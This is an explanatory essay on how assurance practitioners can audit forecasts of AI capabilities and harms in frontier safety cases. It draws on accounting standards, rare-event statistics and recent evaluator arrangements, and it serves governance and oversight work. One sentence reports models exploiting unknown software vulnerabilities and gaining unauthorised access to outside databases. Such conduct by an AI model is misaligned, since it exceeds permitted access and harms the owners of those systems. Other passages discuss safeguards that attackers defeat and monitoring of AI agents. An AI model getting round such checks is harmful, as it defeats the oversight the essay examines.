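# Auditing scenario-based forecasts of AI capabilities and harms in safety cases

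## What these forecasts claim and why past data cannot settle them

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting with acceptably low risk. The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where engineers used to show safety by following fixed design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made anyone examine the whole system closely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, should write safety cases too.

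Typically, the developer writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the result goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. The review is an assurance engagement if the reviewer is independent, works against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to the people who will rely on it. The reviewer is then called the practitioner, or auditor.

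Much of a safety case is ordinary evidence, such as test results, design documents and logs. An AI safety case usually also depends on forecasts of what the system will be able to do next year and how much harm its release would cause. Nobody can check these forecasts the way they would check a test result.

### One safety case, three forecasts

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free online account can use. They aim to show that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried. They divide this argument into red lines, which are dangerous capabilities that the model must be shown to lack. The evidence includes test reports, a report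 from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave), and a record of how experts chose the red lines. The case also has a scope, the conditions under which the argument is valid, such as who has access and what monitoring is in place. The model is considered unsafe until the argument persuades the reader otherwise, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer.

The paper offers this example only as an illustration and does not claim that such a safety case would be good enough. But the example is detailed enough to show where a safety case would use forecasts.

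One forecast covers the period between tests. A test measures the model as it is that day. After release, users find better prompts and build software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and retry (scaffolding), and the developer may train it further. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a buffer: the case covers one year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding plus an allowance for more training, and the developer must write a new case once the model has used up the buffer. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues predict the year's gains by extrapolating past trends, and they list this extrapolation as evidence in the same way as a report.

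The yearly limit on harm needs a different kind of forecast. Tests can show that the model failed certain tasks, but they can't produce a figure like "1 in 10 million a year" on their own. Somebody must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, and how often they would succeed.

The last concerns safeguards. The imaginary developer has an AI assistant that watches for misuse and flags it to staff, but this matters little while the model is too weak to cause the harm. Once the model can cause it, the argument has to rest on the safeguards instead. For the safety case to hold, they must withstand attacks that people will invent after release. A report that they withstood the attacks red-teamers knew of that month is at best indirect evidence that they will.

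### Capability and harm, best estimate and projection

A capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A harm forecast is a claim about the probability or size of harm if someone builds, uses or releases a system. Either can be a best-estimate forecast, in which the author expects the assumptions to come true, or a conditional projection. A conditional projection depends on at least one hypothetical assumption, which the author adopts to see what would follow, without necessarily expecting it to come true. Standards for auditing companies' profit forecasts already make this distinction.

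| | Best-estimate forecast | Conditional projection |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | No model that we release before December 2027 will be able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. | If we train the next model with ten times the computing power, it will be able to break into such a network. |
| **Harm** | In its first year of release, this model will add less than 1 in 10,000 to the probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. | If someone steals the model and strips out its safeguards, it will add up to 1 in 500 to that yearly probability. |

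Capability forecasts can eventually be checked. If a developer forecasts a test result for December 2027, it can run the test then, and over several rounds a forecaster can build up a record of hits and misses. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accepted that a good record would give some confidence. But they wrote that evaluators did not have one yet and might not get one in time, because only a few generations of models may separate harmless systems from dangerous ones. They also stressed that evaluators can interact with an existing model but can only infer what a future one will do. Developers who want warning of a dangerous skill look for simpler skills that they expect to appear first. This works only if the simpler skills do appear first, and early enough for someone to notice and stop.

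A harm forecast can be wrong even when the capability forecast is correct. A model may acquire a dangerous skill that nobody misuses, or it may stay below every threshold and still do damage by a route that the people who set the thresholds did not think of.

The distinction between best estimates and projections matters mostly for what a reader may conclude. A projection can be sound and still be no guide to what a board should expect, if its condition is far-fetched. It can also become misleading when a summary drops the condition, for example when "If the monitoring works as designed, the added risk is below 1 in 10,000" in an annex becomes "the added risk is below 1 in 10,000" in the summary. For the buffer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, "The model is safe as long as its gains stay inside the buffer" is a conditional projection, while "Its gains will stay inside the buffer for a year"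 is a best estimate. A decision to release the model for a year needs separate evidence for both.

### What a clean record can show

The record so far cannot settle whether these forecasts are right, even though AI systems have been in wide use for some years and none has killed a thousand people.

Suppose the probability of the event is the same every year, *p*, and the years are independent. The chance of seeing *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring; anything higher and the record would be a surprising stroke of luck. So we set

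(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Hence

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By statisticians' rule of three, 100 years without the event support the claim that its yearly probability is below about 3%. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 such years, and the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, 1 in 10 million, would take about 30 million.

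A decade without incident gives almost no basis for telling whether the annual risk is 1 in 10,000 or ten times as high. The chance of ten such years is 99.9% if the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and 99.0% if it is 1 in 1,000.

A developer may try to get around this shortage of data by pooling systems. For example, observing 300 systems for 100 years gives 30,000 system-years of data. Pooling works when the systems are alike and fail independently. But AI models in use at the same time often share training methods, data and weaknesses, and a prompt that defeats the safeguards of one may defeat those of several. A hundred deployments may therefore provide far less evidence than a hundred independent trials. A developer may also take a Bayesian approach, starting with a prior opinion about the risk and updating it on the record. This can produce a very low risk estimate from very few years of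 data, but the estimate is then low almost entirely because of the prior, and the reviewer must still ask where the prior came from.

The more promising approach is to break the harm into steps and measure how often the more common steps happen. Nobody has a useful frequency for mass-casualty attacks with AI help, but researchers can measure how often a model complies with a dangerous request, or how often monitoring catches a planted violation. They can then estimate the probability of the rare event by multiplying the probabilities of more common ones. This estimate relies on someone choosing the right steps and judging correctly how they depend on each other, and neither judgment comes from the data.

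The calculation so far is too favorable because it treats every year as a repeat of the same trial. An aircraft type may fly for decades with modest changes, but a frontier model may be replaced within months, and its tools, users and attackers change even while it is in service. Years without an event under earlier models are therefore evidence about those models rather than the present one. If the present model has been in use for six months without an event, the exact formula puts the upper bound on its yearly probability of an event above 99%, which is too high to be useful.

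The change need not be for the worse, since safeguards improve too. But a clean record has recently proved a poor guide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, looks back on the year after California passed its frontier AI law and finds that risks which had been hypothetical are now documented: models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These were not mass-casualty events, but anyone who had extrapolated from a quiet 2025 would have been wrong about such intrusions within a year.

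The same shortage of events makes it hard to show that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think they are effective and critics say they give false assurance, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, partly because of the nature of the risks. A numerical claim about rare AI harm therefore has to come from scenarios and expert judgement, which the practitioner has to examine.

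### Who asks for outside review

Several laws and one prominent pledge now involve outsiders in AI risk management. As of December 2026, none of the five discussed here requires a developer to have an independent practitioner examine a forecast. They call for forecasts or outside checks, and those checks mainly cover the model or the developer's procedures.

The European Union goes furthest in demanding these forecasts. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one voluntary way for developers to meet binding duties in the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises the commitments of signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. These signatories must write risk scenarios, model the risk, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in numbers or words, and estimate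 when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far. They must also leave safety margins for capabilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

Outside evaluators receive access to the model and test the model rather than the estimates. The developer sends the estimates to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for these rules, in an unredacted description of its risk framework and in a report due before release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request information and to order a model's recall. The regulator can therefore challenge a forecast, but the Code does not require the developer to hire anyone independent to do so first.

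California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which compares the state laws, its main duties require frontier developers to publish and maintain a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Ziosi describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The law does not require developers to commission an independent audit of their forecasts or procedures. Ziosi also notes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, so the state still relies on companies' claims more than it can verify them.

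New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened its registration portal, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally.

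One provision comes close to requiring outside review of harm forecasts. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer's framework to describe in detail how the developer handles a list of matters. One of these, given in full in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is the use of third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and how well the mitigations work. Assessing the potential for catastrophe is effectively forecasting harm. On this wording, however, the developer must only describe its practice, and the provision does not set how thorough that practice must be. The description has some force because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the developer is bound only to as much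 outside review as it promises. The Paypers adds that a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review the frameworks. This work covers systems and procedures, and may extend to the forecasts if the centre chooses to examine them.

Illinois has the firmest audit requirement. SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's and New York's but adds independent audits of safety compliance, due annually from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer met its obligations. If a developer's framework commits it to a new capability forecast every six months, the auditor can confirm that staff produced two in the year. The audit covers the quality of those forecasts only if the framework sets a standard for it, and few developers will set one unless asked.

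In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage that leaves room for making these steps law later. The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This assessment covers the developer's current procedures, so a company could pass without making any forecast.

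The accord also does not settle who the outside assessor should be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and stands to gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

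The most recent news is from a meeting on 3 December 2026. The White House said afterwards that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The order is awkward because an auditor who starts in December may wait a month for the standards to audit against.

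Barnett and Thiergart propose the rule that is missing from all five. Developers would have to list and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, including those they use to forecast future models. Third-party experts would review the justifications, and development would stop where these were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so a strict regulator might have to halt frontier development altogether. They accept that consequence, but most legislators so far have not. Until a law requires such a review, practitioners who examine a forecast will usually do so because a developer or its board wanted the work done, and they will have to find their own criteria because no statute supplies them.

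## Accepting the engagement and choosing the standard

Before looking at any evidence, the practitioner has to settle who will rely on the report, what exactly the developer claims, what to measure the claim against, and how much assurance the evidence could support. Some engagements should end at this stage. Accountants have written rules for all of these decisions, first for company profits and later for sustainability reports, and most of the rules work for AI safety cases too. The main exception is the rules' lenient treatment of hypothetical assumptions, which could let a developer keep its most important claim out of the examination.

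Suppose a developer wants assurance on this sentence from its safety case: "In its first year of release, this model will add less than 1 in 10,000 to the probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people."

### The parties and the claim

The most general rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards accounting firms use in much of the world. Its ISAE 3000 (Revised), published in the *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022), covers assurance on anything other than past financial results. The standard separates five roles. The responsible party, here the developer, is accountable for what is being examined. The measurer or evaluator, who could be the developer's own forecasting team or a consultancy, produces the forecast figure. The engaging party hires the practitioner, the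 practitioner examines the figure, and the intended users rely on the report. A developer may fill the first three roles, but the intended users must include someone else, such as a regulator.

The practitioner must also settle who does the forecasting. In an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks somebody else's estimate, while in a direct engagement the practitioner makes the estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did something close to a direct engagement in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to conclude that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

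A practitioner who helped the developer build a forecast can't then attest to it. Similarly, the US Securities and Exchange Commission holds that companies should not name someone as an outside reviewer of a financial projection if that person actively helped prepare it. *Financial Forecasts and Projections* (AT 301), a standard of the PCAOB, records this position in a note. The PCAOB is the US regulator of public-company auditors.

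The developer's sentence is too vague to examine as written. It leaves out when the year starts, which version of the model and safeguards it covers, and what level of risk without the model is used for comparison. It is also unclear whether 1 in 10,000 is the developer's central estimate or a figure the developer is 95% sure the risk won't exceed. The practitioner should get the answers in writing, along with a list of the assumptions, each labeled as a best estimate or hypothetical.

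A year may also be too long. Under ISAE 3400, the IAASB's standard on financial forecasts, a forecast should not extend beyond the period for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions. For a new product, the forecast could be short and broken into weeks or months. If AI development is speeding up as much as METR found, a developer might have a reasonable basis for the next three months but very little for the nine after that. The practitioner can then propose a claim that covers a shorter period and has a renewal date.

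### Which standard to use

ISAE 3000 is the natural choice for an AI safety case because it applies to almost any subject. ISAE 3400 and AT 301 deal with forecasts more directly, but only financial ones. A practitioner can borrow their procedures for a harm forecast, but shouldn't write that the work complied with them.

Chapter 11 of IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) is the closest match in subject. It applies ISAE 3400's distinction between forecasts and projections to non-financial claims about the future, such as an oil company's plan to reach net zero by 2050. The guidance is not mandatory.

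ISSA 5000, the IAASB's new standard for sustainability reports, also covers any forward-looking statements in them. A harm forecast in a developer's sustainability report would arguably fall under it, while the same forecast in a safety case would stay under ISAE 3000. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17029, sets requirements for bodies that check claims. Under it, verification confirms that a claim about something that has already happened is true, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended use or projected outcome is plausible. "The model failed all 40 tests in November" is a claim to verify, and "no user will get it to pass them in 2027" is one to validate. A single certificate covering both would make the prediction look as well established as the test result.

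| Standard | Covers | What the practitioner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **ISAE 3000 (Revised)** | Anything except past financial information | Whether the claim is free of material error when measured against the criteria, with reasonable or limited assurance |
| **ISAE 3400** | Financial forecasts and projections | Usually, that nothing suggested the assumptions are an unreasonable basis; also, an opinion that management calculated the figures properly from them |
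| **AT 301** | Financial forecasts and projections, in the US | An opinion that the assumptions provide a reasonable basis, taking any hypothetical ones as given |
| **IAASB guidance, chapter 11** | Non-financial claims about the future | Whether a forecast's assumptions have a reasonable basis, whether hypothetical ones fit the purpose, and whether the preparer followed the criteria |
| **ISSA 5000** | Sustainability information | Whether the information is free of material error, with reasonable or limited assurance |
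| **ISO/IEC 17029** | Claims in any field | That a claim about the future is plausible (validation) or a claim about the past is true (verification) |

None of these lets the practitioner conclude that a forecast will come true.

The engagement letter should name the edition of the standard, since several have changed recently. As of December 2026, ISAE 3000 (Revised) is still the general standard, but older printings refer to ISQC 1, a quality-control standard that ISQM 1 replaced in 2022. ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies it will first apply to the 2027 report. The PCAOB's AT 301 dates from 2001. The American Institute of CPAs, which originally wrote it, has replaced its own version with AT-C section 305, which US practitioners working outside the PCAOB's rules should use. ISO/IEC 17029 dates from 2019, and a body using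 it also needs a programme with detailed rules for the kind of claim it is checking. Such programmes exist for greenhouse-gas claims, but somebody would probably have to write one for AI harm forecasts.

### Five tests for the criteria

Criteria are the benchmarks used to evaluate the claim. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner may accept the engagement only if the criteria are suitable, which means they pass five tests.

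| Test | What the criterion must do | A criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance** | Produce information that helps users decide | "Forecast the model's score on a public biology exam," when the decision is whether to release it |
| **Completeness** | Leave out nothing likely to change the decision | A rule that covers misuse by customers but not theft of the model |
| **Reliability** | Lead competent people to similar results | "Use appropriate expert judgement" |
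| **Neutrality** | Avoid favouring one answer | A rule that lets the developer drop experts it finds alarmist |
| **Understandability** | Produce information that users can follow | A risk score from 1 to 5 on an undefined in-house scale |

Reliability is probably the hardest test to pass. A better criterion for the example would require the developer to break the risk into named steps, give a probability and a source for each, label the hypothetical assumptions, and show how much the total changes when each assumption does. Two practitioners could apply this criterion and mostly agree on whether the developer had met it. However, the report should include the caveat that a forecast could meet the criterion in full and still be wrong by a factor of ten, because the criterion tests how the developer made the forecast rather than how accurate it is.

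In chapter 11, the IAASB adds that criteria for a forecast may need to include rules for disclosing its assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Users must also be able to see the criteria. If the developer measures its forecast against a confidential threshold document, a member of the public who reads "the forecast meets our criteria" learns almost nothing.

A developer may offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, as a shortcut. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown of the AI audit firm BABL AI explains that such a certificate shows that a company has a conforming process for managing AI risk, but a company with an excellent process can still release a harmful system. He also distinguishes established criteria, which recognised bodies issue and practitioners may presume suitable, from criteria developed for a single engagement.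 Most AI criteria are of the second kind, so the practitioner has to test their suitability rather than presume it.

### How much assurance is attainable

According to paragraph 379 of the IAASB's guidance, a practitioner can examine whether the assumptions in a forecast have a reasonable basis, whether hypothetical assumptions are consistent with the purpose of the information, and whether the preparer followed the criteria in getting from the assumptions to the result. The practitioner can't determine whether the forecast outcome will happen.

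Still, paragraph 378 of the guidance says a practitioner can sometimes obtain assurance on the likelihood or potential impact of a risk, if there are suitable criteria and appropriate evidence. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI harm. The paragraph also warns that likelihoods can change quickly for reasons the company doesn't know about or control, which fits AI attackers fairly well.

Paragraph 382 lists the evidence to consider. Some of it concerns the people and the process:

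- who oversees the forecast, and whether internal controls provide a reasonable basis for the assumptions and data;
- the preparer's experience and competence;
- how accurate the preparer's earlier forecasts were, and why they missed;
- whether the practitioner's own team needs outside expertise.

Other items concern how the preparer got to the figure:

- the sources behind the assumptions and how reliable they are;
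- the models and methods used;
- how reliable those methods are and how relevant to this subject;
- the documents that support the assumptions and the calculation.

The rest concern the future event and what readers learn about it:

- the length of the period;
- how prone the subject is to change, and how sensitive the assumptions are;
- how far the outcome is under the company's control;
- what progress, plans and resources support the stated outcome;
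- what the preparer discloses about assumptions, methods and baselines.

A practitioner can go through this list in a day or two and learn a lot about whether to take the job. In the example, the documents and methods may be in good order, but the track record will be thin because, as Barnett and Thiergart noted, evaluators don't yet have one. Even a good record would count for less here, because the guidance treats past accuracy as less persuasive when the subject is volatile. The developer controls its safeguards and release date, but not how many people will try to misuse the model.

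ISAE 3400 is more cautious by default. Because evidence about the future is speculative, the auditor normally gives only moderate assurance on the assumptions, though the IAASB permits a positive opinion where the evidence is good enough. The same report can also include a firmer opinion that management calculated the result properly from its assumptions. The auditor of an AI forecast could likewise give reasonable assurance on past test results and arithmetic, limited assurance on the assumptions, and no assurance on the outcome.

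Practitioners shouldn't use limited assurance to try to solve every difficulty. It requires less work than reasonable assurance, but the work must still increase users' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. If nobody has evidence about how often attackers will succeed, performing fewer procedures won't help.

Wide ranges cause a similar problem. The guidance allows a practitioner to evaluate whether a forecast lies within a reasonable range of outcomes. Suppose the reasonable range for the example runs from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 500. The developer's figure lies inside it, and so would a figure twenty times higher. The conclusion "the estimate is within a reasonable range" would be correct, but a board whose limit is 1 in 10,000 couldn't use it to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

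### The hypothetical-assumption trap

Best-estimate assumptions need support. Under the PCAOB's AT 301, for instance, the preponderance of the information must support each significant one. Hypothetical assumptions need hardly any support, but the auditor checks that they are consistent with the purpose of the projection and, under ISAE 3400, that there is no reason to believe they are clearly unrealistic.

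The rule makes sense in its original setting. In AT 301's sample report, a company projects its finances on the assumption that a bank grants it a loan to expand its plant, and the report is intended only for the company and the bank. It would be silly to demand evidence that the bank will grant the loan, since the bank itself makes that decision.

Now suppose the AI developer rewrites its sentence as "Assuming the safeguards hold, this model will add less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people," and labels the assumption hypothetical. The assumption isn't clearly unrealistic, and a hurried practitioner may agree that it fits the purpose. The practitioner then examines everything else, finds it reasonable given the assumption, and signs. Nobody has examined whether the safeguards will hold, although the release decision depends on it. The reader, unlike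 the bank, has no control over the assumption and knows less about it than the developer does.

Some arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Say the added risk is 1 in 20,000 a year if the safeguards hold and 1 in 500 if they fail, and treat them as either holding or failing for the whole year. If *q* is the probability that they fail, the added risk is

(1 − *q*) × 1/20,000 + *q* × 1/500.

This stays below 1 in 10,000 only if *q* is less than about 2.6%. At *q* = 10%, the added risk is about 1 in 4,100, more than twice the limit. So the original, unconditional sentence is true only if the safeguards have more than about a 97.4% chance of lasting the year. That is a strong claim about safeguards that people will try to defeat, and an auditor who accepted the label "hypothetical" would be accepting the claim without evidence.

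To reclassify the assumption, the practitioner can start by asking the developer, in writing, whether it expects the safeguards to hold. AT 301 similarly requires management to sign a letter that identifies the hypothetical assumptions, describes how they limit the usefulness of the projection, and indicates whether they are improbable. If the developer does expect the safeguards to hold, the assumption is a best estimate by definition and needs support like any other. If the developer doesn't expect this or won't say, the board should not release the model on the basis of the projection.

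The practitioner should then take the purpose test more seriously than the hurried practitioner did. This safety case is meant to show that the model is safe enough to release. Assuming that the safeguards hold takes for granted much of what the case is supposed to show, so the assumption doesn't fit that purpose. It would fit a narrower one, such as working out how much risk would remain even with perfect safeguards.

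The developer should then split its sentence into a conditional projection ("If the safeguards hold, the added risk is at most 1 in 20,000") and a best-estimate forecast ("The probability that the safeguards fail within a year is below 2.6%"). The practitioner needs evidence for both before concluding anything about the total. If the developer won't make the second claim, the practitioner should decline the engagement, because under ISAE 3400 an auditor should not accept work on information that the auditor believes is inappropriate for its intended use.

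Some hypothetical assumptions are legitimate. A developer can assume that someone steals the model and strips out its safeguards, because the purpose is to explore a bad outcome and the reader isn't meant to expect it. The practitioner also can't demand evidence for every assumption. AT 301 acknowledges in a note that listing them all is impossible and that some very important ones, such as peace and the absence of natural disasters, usually go unstated. The assumptions to worry about are those that make the system look safer, that would reverse the decision if false, and that the developer can investigate.

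The practitioner should also count the hypothetical assumptions. The PCAOB warns that as these grow in number and significance, the practitioner may no longer be able to judge the presentation as a whole by finding support for the remaining assumptions. A safety case that assumes monitoring works, staff are honest and nobody steals the model may leave very little to examine.

### Projections in published safety cases

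AT 301 also limits who may see a projection. Limited use means use by the company and people negotiating directly with it, and general use means use by anyone else. A bank considering a loan can ask the company to explain an assumption, but someone reading an investment brochure can't, and the most useful figure for that reader is the one the company expects. So only a forecast is appropriate for general use. A practitioner shouldn't agree to be named alongside a projection meant for general use unless it supplements a forecast.

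A safety case on a developer's website is for general use in this sense. AT 301 doesn't govern it, but the reasoning applies almost unchanged, because the public can't question the developer about its assumptions any more than small investors can question a company about its forecasts. Practitioners who followed the rule would refuse to put their names to a published safety case whose only harm figure was conditional on the safeguards holding. The developer would also have to publish a best estimate, with the conditional figures as supplements.

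The same practitioner could report on those conditional figures to the board or a regulator. The PCAOB counts submission to a regulatory agency as limited use, and a regulator can ask questions. But the law sometimes requires agencies to make restricted reports public, as AT 301 mentions in a note. A practitioner who reports to a state regulator should therefore find out beforehand whether the report could become a public record, and word it so that the condition is obvious to outsiders.

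AT 301's rule might lead some developers to publish less. A company that is willing to publish "if the safeguards hold, the risk is at most 1 in 20,000" may not want to publish a best estimate that includes the chance of failure. Under ISAE 3400, which is less strict, the auditor considers whether distribution will be general or limited and warns readers in the report that the projection may not suit other purposes. AT 301's rule seems the better model for safety cases because a summary can easily omit a condition.

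### Whether anyone can assure these forecasts

Brown argues that the profession already has the framework it needs to deliver AI assurance. ISAE 3000 settles who the parties are, what independence means, how much evidence to gather and how to report. The profession mainly lacks the content, above all suitable criteria for technical claims. He also lists two smaller gaps: guidance on applying ideas such as sufficient evidence to systems whose output varies from run to run, and practitioners trained in both assurance and AI.

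Brown's main precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, including of the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. By Brown's account, the large accounting firms coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. There were hardly any criteria for this, so each firm put together its own from the law and its own judgement. Brown concludes that the framework worked but the criteria didn't yet exist. His firm sells AI audits and lobbied for the Commission's approach, so he has an interest in defending it, though he does report the difficulties with auditing algorithms.

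Digital Services Act audits are a weaker precedent for auditing forecasts than for auditing other AI claims. An auditor with enough access can test a platform's algorithm, but can't test a harm forecast in the same way, because it is about attacks that haven't happened. The procedural part of these audits resembles checking that a developer made a harm forecast, but they provide little guidance on how to judge whether the forecast was good.

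The case for refusing the engagement starts with the weakness of the evidence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators both accept that today's tests fall well short of guaranteeing that a system will do what people want. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn anything from a test beyond the specific settings in which it took place. A harm forecast has to generalize from those settings to the world. If that generalization can't be supported, an assurance report may do harm by making a guess look like a finding.

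Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must expect to have suitable criteria and enough evidence before starting. If either is missing and the client can't fix the problem, the practitioner may not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, and even then may not claim to have followed the standard. So if Brown is right that the criteria are missing, the framework he recommends will often require practitioners to decline assurance engagements.

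The two positions are closer than they look, because criteria can be written for a single engagement. The practitioner could reasonably accept an engagement to assess whether a developer built its forecast by a stated method from supportable assumptions. But the practitioner should refuse to give assurance on a number like Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million a year, because no available evidence could distinguish that risk from one ten times higher.

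### Independence, payment and access

ISAE 3000 allows a practitioner to accept an engagement only if they have no reason to believe that the ethical rules, including those on independence, will be broken. Independence is a real concern in AI because the developer usually picks the assessor, often pays for the work, and controls the information. Credit ratings paid for by issuers are a well-known example of a similar conflict of interest.

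Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluation work by Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. This appointment is in tension with Anthropic's definition. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. These nonprofits wouldn't depend on Anthropic for fees, but they may still want to be invited back.

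In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, setting standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and imposing a cooling-off period on people who move between the industry and audit firms in either direction. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its many authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the problem well and have an interest in how it is solved.

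The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far an auditor must take the company's word. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on company statements and look at risk across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet, but at AAL-4 auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

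These levels measure something different from reasonable and limited assurance, and a report could state both. For forecasts, the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 may be particularly important. A developer's best information about next year's models includes its training plans, computing budget and results from unreleased systems. An auditor who sees only what the developer hands over can check the forecast in the safety case, but can't tell whether another team has written a more worrying one.

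Assessors can get deeper access by working inside the company. GovAI's September 2026 proposal, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommends giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. GovAI wants developers to begin with at least three areas: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls and permissions for those agents, and model alignment. These areas don't include forecasts, but an embedded assessor would be well placed to see what goes into them.

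Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. This arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

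OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms are more restrictive than those of Anthropic's agreement with METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or for security or intellectual property reasons, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), a less hostile observer, also concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement doesn't meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access, though he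 welcomes the choice of assessors.

Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI debug models during training, and ITPro reports that the main audience for the work is OpenAI's own researchers. This could be very valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to assurance. If Goodfire later had to attest to a forecast about those models, it would partly be judging its own work.

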